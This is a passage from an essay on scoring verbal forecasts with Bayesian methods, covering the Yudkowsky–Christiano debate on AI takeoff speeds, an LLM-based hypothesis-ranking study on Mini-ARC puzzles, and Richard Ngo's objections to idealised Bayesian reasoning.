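In terms of the score, Yudkowsky was penalizing Christiano's view for extra complexity. But an exception for neglected fields takes only a few bits to state, and it implies that jumps should be rare in well-funded fields. Suppose smooth progress gives each well-funded field a 5% chance of a jump over some period, and Yudkowsky's view gives it 20%. Ten such fields without a jump would favour smooth progress by 2.5 bits. If one of the ten had a jump, the lead would shrink to 0.2 bits. The result depends mostly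 on how one classifies events like AlphaFold 2, and the two men had not agreed on how to do that.

They couldn't agree on what to measure either. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought such data would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. If someone later identifies the right measure, the graph will show steady growth throughout. Christiano could cite the smooth graph and Yudkowsky the sudden change in society, so this history would hardly favour either until they agreed on which of the two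 they were forecasting.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the recent past supported his own view. Yudkowsky had earlier debated Robin Hanson, and he said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction, away from Hanson's position, than he had expected. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about those years, had been much more wrong than right. Because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had caught his opponents unprepared, Christiano asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims concerned a later stage of AI. Christiano thought his own approach would fit the history of Go programs, but said he shouldn't get too much credit because this was partly a retrodiction.

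The record was still unclear three years later. In *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, Max H (2024) describes an increasingly common opinion that the smoothness of scaling and the behaviour of language models were evidence against Yudkowsky's models. As the title suggests, one has to know what those models implied before judging whether the evidence counts against them.

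Yudkowsky and Christiano did state probabilities for one event. In late 2021, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 1 bit. This is weak evidence about whether AI will end the world, but because both stated their probabilities in advance, we can calculate its strength without relying on anyone's memory.

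### Giving a verbal view a likelihood

The most thorough solution is to write the view as a program, or at least as a table that gives every possible outcome a probability. Whoever writes the table has to decide what the view excludes, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the table is a new model, and someone else could write a different one from the same sentence. The broad and narrow versions both express "the brain has a special architecture", yet they differ by 7.2 bits on three milestones. To score the sentence itself, we'd have to average over the tables that people might reasonably write, using weights chosen beforehand.

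Even then, some Bayesians would hesitate to compare the results. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2007) uses Bayesian inference to summarise his uncertainty within a model, but not between models. Someone who followed this practice could use a table to derive and check a view's forecasts, but would not calculate odds between two tables.

A second safeguard is to have the people who hold the architecture view state its likelihoods, in answer to questions from their opponents, since Cannell described both views and favoured one of them. If they gave GPT-3 a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, scale's lead would fall by 1.6 bits. Their opponents could then ask whether 0.7 is enough for all the histories in which scaling had not produced such a system by 2020, and a believer in special architecture might not accept that it is.

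Imagining an opponent's answers doesn't work nearly as well. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't restate one of Christiano's arguments in a way that Christiano would recognise. A reader of *Against strong bayesianism* complained that characters in invented dialogues almost never give the smart version of the view they represent.

Both sides should also agree on the list of events before anyone assigns likelihoods. Each side already knows which past events will help it, so they need a rule for choosing. They might take every task that a survey of AI listed as unsolved in 2010, including those on which progress was slow. If each side instead nominated an equal number of events, it would choose its best examples, and the total would partly measure who had searched harder.

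### Asking a language model

Language models can write and judge hypotheses much faster than people can. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, used them this way on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, objects stretch upwards in even columns and downwards in odd ones.

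The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the objects in the example grids and usually asked for six possible rules in words. They scored each rule h by

score(h) = simplicity(h) × accuracy(h)

simplicity(h) = 1 − (L(h) − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

Here L(h) is the length of the rule's text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest candidates, and accuracy is the share of cells in the examples that the rule gets right. The researchers rescale the scores to add up to 1, then take a vote among the rules on the colour of each cell in the new grid.

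They compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which used the same rules and gave them equal priors. It weighted each rule by

(1 − ε)ᶜ × (ε/(K − 1))ʷ

where c and w are the numbers of right and wrong cells in the examples, K is the number of colours and ε is an assumed error rate. The results cover three runs.

| Run | Simplicity and accuracy | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating columns, 6 rules | 64% | 48% |
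| Moving a shape to the centre, 6 rules | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating columns, 20 rules | 60% | 64% |

The grids have 25 cells, so simplicity weighting won by four cells in one run and lost by one in another. Barber and colleagues also consider its forecasts better calibrated because they were less confident when the rules were unreliable. Three runs are too few to show better calibration, and lower confidence worsens the score when a forecast is right. In the second run, both methods predicted every cell correctly, but simplicity weighting gave the correct colours of the central object only about 81% probability, compared with at least 96% under model averaging. Simplicity weighting therefore lost about 0.3 bits on each of those cells under the logarithmic score, while model averaging lost less than 0.06.

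The method also resembles Solomonoff's theory less than its name suggests. A rule halfway in length between the shortest and the longest gets half the maximum simplicity, even if it is hundreds of bits longer than the shortest. Accuracy is a very weak substitute for likelihood. A rule that gets 90% of the cells right scores only 2% more than an equally long rule that gets 88%. With ten colours and an error rate of 10%, the formula for model averaging would multiply a rule's weight by 81 for each extra correct cell. Barber and colleagues report much closer weights for two rules with these accuracies, 0.242 and 0.198, so accuracy must have had much less effect in their version of model averaging.

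One can score a Mini-ARC rule by applying it to a grid and counting the mistakes, but a claim about timelines such as "intelligence comes from scale" has no comparable output to check. A language model would have to guess the likelihoods as well as the hypotheses, and its guesses could be biased because its training data already covers AlexNet and GPT-3. Measuring simplicity by counting tokens would also favor "a witch did it", which is short but not a simple explanation. And no scoring method can pick the right hypothesis if it isn't among the candidates. In the first run, none of GPT-4's six rules fully captured the alternating columns, although a person can state the puzzle's exact rule in one sentence.

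A language model could still help with the clerical work by turning a verbal view into fifty different tables of probabilities, which would show how much the score depends on interpretation. A model trained only on text from before 2012 could estimate how surprising AlexNet would have been under each view.

### Ngo's case against the Bayesian ideal

Ngo doubts that idealised Bayesian reasoning is a useful guide to questions like these. He accepts Bayesian statistics but objects to treating the ideal as the standard that all good reasoning approximates. He compares a Solomonoff predictor to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every action in a gigantic table. The table could contain the best action for every situation in the next million years, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking. A Solomonoff predictor simulates every possible universe, and Ngo sees no reason to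 expect that human reasoning is a small-scale version of this.

In Ngo's dialogue, the literal-minded character proposes to become more like an ideal Bayesian by calculating her beliefs to more decimal places, considering any hypothesis that comes into her head and ignoring evidence she has already seen. Her friend rejects each idea on grounds of common sense. Ngo concludes that people use intuition to decide which features of the ideal to copy, and that the mathematics then gives the result an illusion of objectivity. This fairly describes the milestone totals above, which were exact sums of guesses.

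Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) also objects that measuring evidence in bits makes sense only when we already have the right hypotheses. If we want to know whether a stranger is called Mark, learning the person's sex gives us about one bit. But if every doctoral student in fundamental physics had contributed one bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have finished long ago. Most of the work is constructing a theory worth testing. Ngo also points out that models can be partly true. A sphere, for example, is a false model of the Earth but a much better one than a flat disc. He therefore regards Bayesianism as a special case that applies when we have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

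The milestone comparison doesn't meet those conditions. The original likelihoods give the scale view a probability of 95% if the two views have equal priors and there are no other candidates. Now suppose someone proposes a third view, that scale produces new abilities only after researchers find a suitable architecture for each. If this view gives the four milestones a joint probability of 0.09, and all three views start with equal priors, the scale view's probability falls to 39%. Its odds against the original architecture view are still 19 to 1, but the 95% depended on there being only two candidates.

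Several readers defended the ideal. One compared a Solomonoff predictor to the Carnot engine, the most efficient engine theoretically possible. Its equations alone won't make a car more efficient, but a good engine designer should know them. Another said that Ngo's argument would also rule out thermodynamics and much of computer science, which successfully use infinite limits to study finite systems. This is a strong reply to the claim that limits are uninformative in general. But another reader pointed out that the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying large matrices are useless in practice, so one has to show in each new field that the limit is a good guide.

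Another reader gave an example from a company's spelling checker. The reader noticed that the program was combining a prior with evidence, and that two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason. The engineers had chosen them using test data that overlapped with the training data, and fixing this improved the program. The ideal did help someone find a mistake in this case, but the program already calculated probabilities.

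The first long reply to *Why I'm not a Bayesian* argues that partial truth doesn't require a new theory. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off the figure might be, and a Bayesian model can include that error. The reply concedes that Bayesianism offers little help in building such models. In another exchange about the piece, one reader proposed treating vague categories as statistical clusters, and another answered that the words we use to clarify vague language are somewhat vague themselves. The milestones are vague in this way too, because the description of the event behind every likelihood included the phrase "mainly by applying more computing power to known methods".

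An essay from the AI blog Planned Obsolescence argues in the opposite direction from Ngo. It compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions that an ideal Bayesian would use, and argues that science therefore reaches the truth much more slowly than some individuals do. People concerned about AI may not have time to wait for evidence that meets scientific standards, which is a good reason to consider verbal arguments. But it doesn't make anyone's guesses about the likelihoods of those arguments more accurate.

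Ngo later turned to Garrabrant induction as a possible replacement for Bayesianism. In this theory, simple algorithms trade on a market and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders don't have to bet on everything, and they earn money only from events that happen after they join. Supporters of a verbal view could similarly give probabilities for the few events on which their view has implications and accept the prevailing forecast for everything else, which would leave their score unchanged. They couldn't choose their events in hindsight, but they would also get no credit for past events such as Deep Blue or GPT-3. Ngo thinks this is too strict, since scientists let old evidence support a new theory, though they give it less weight than a successful prediction. He hasn't found a formula for how much less weight it should get.
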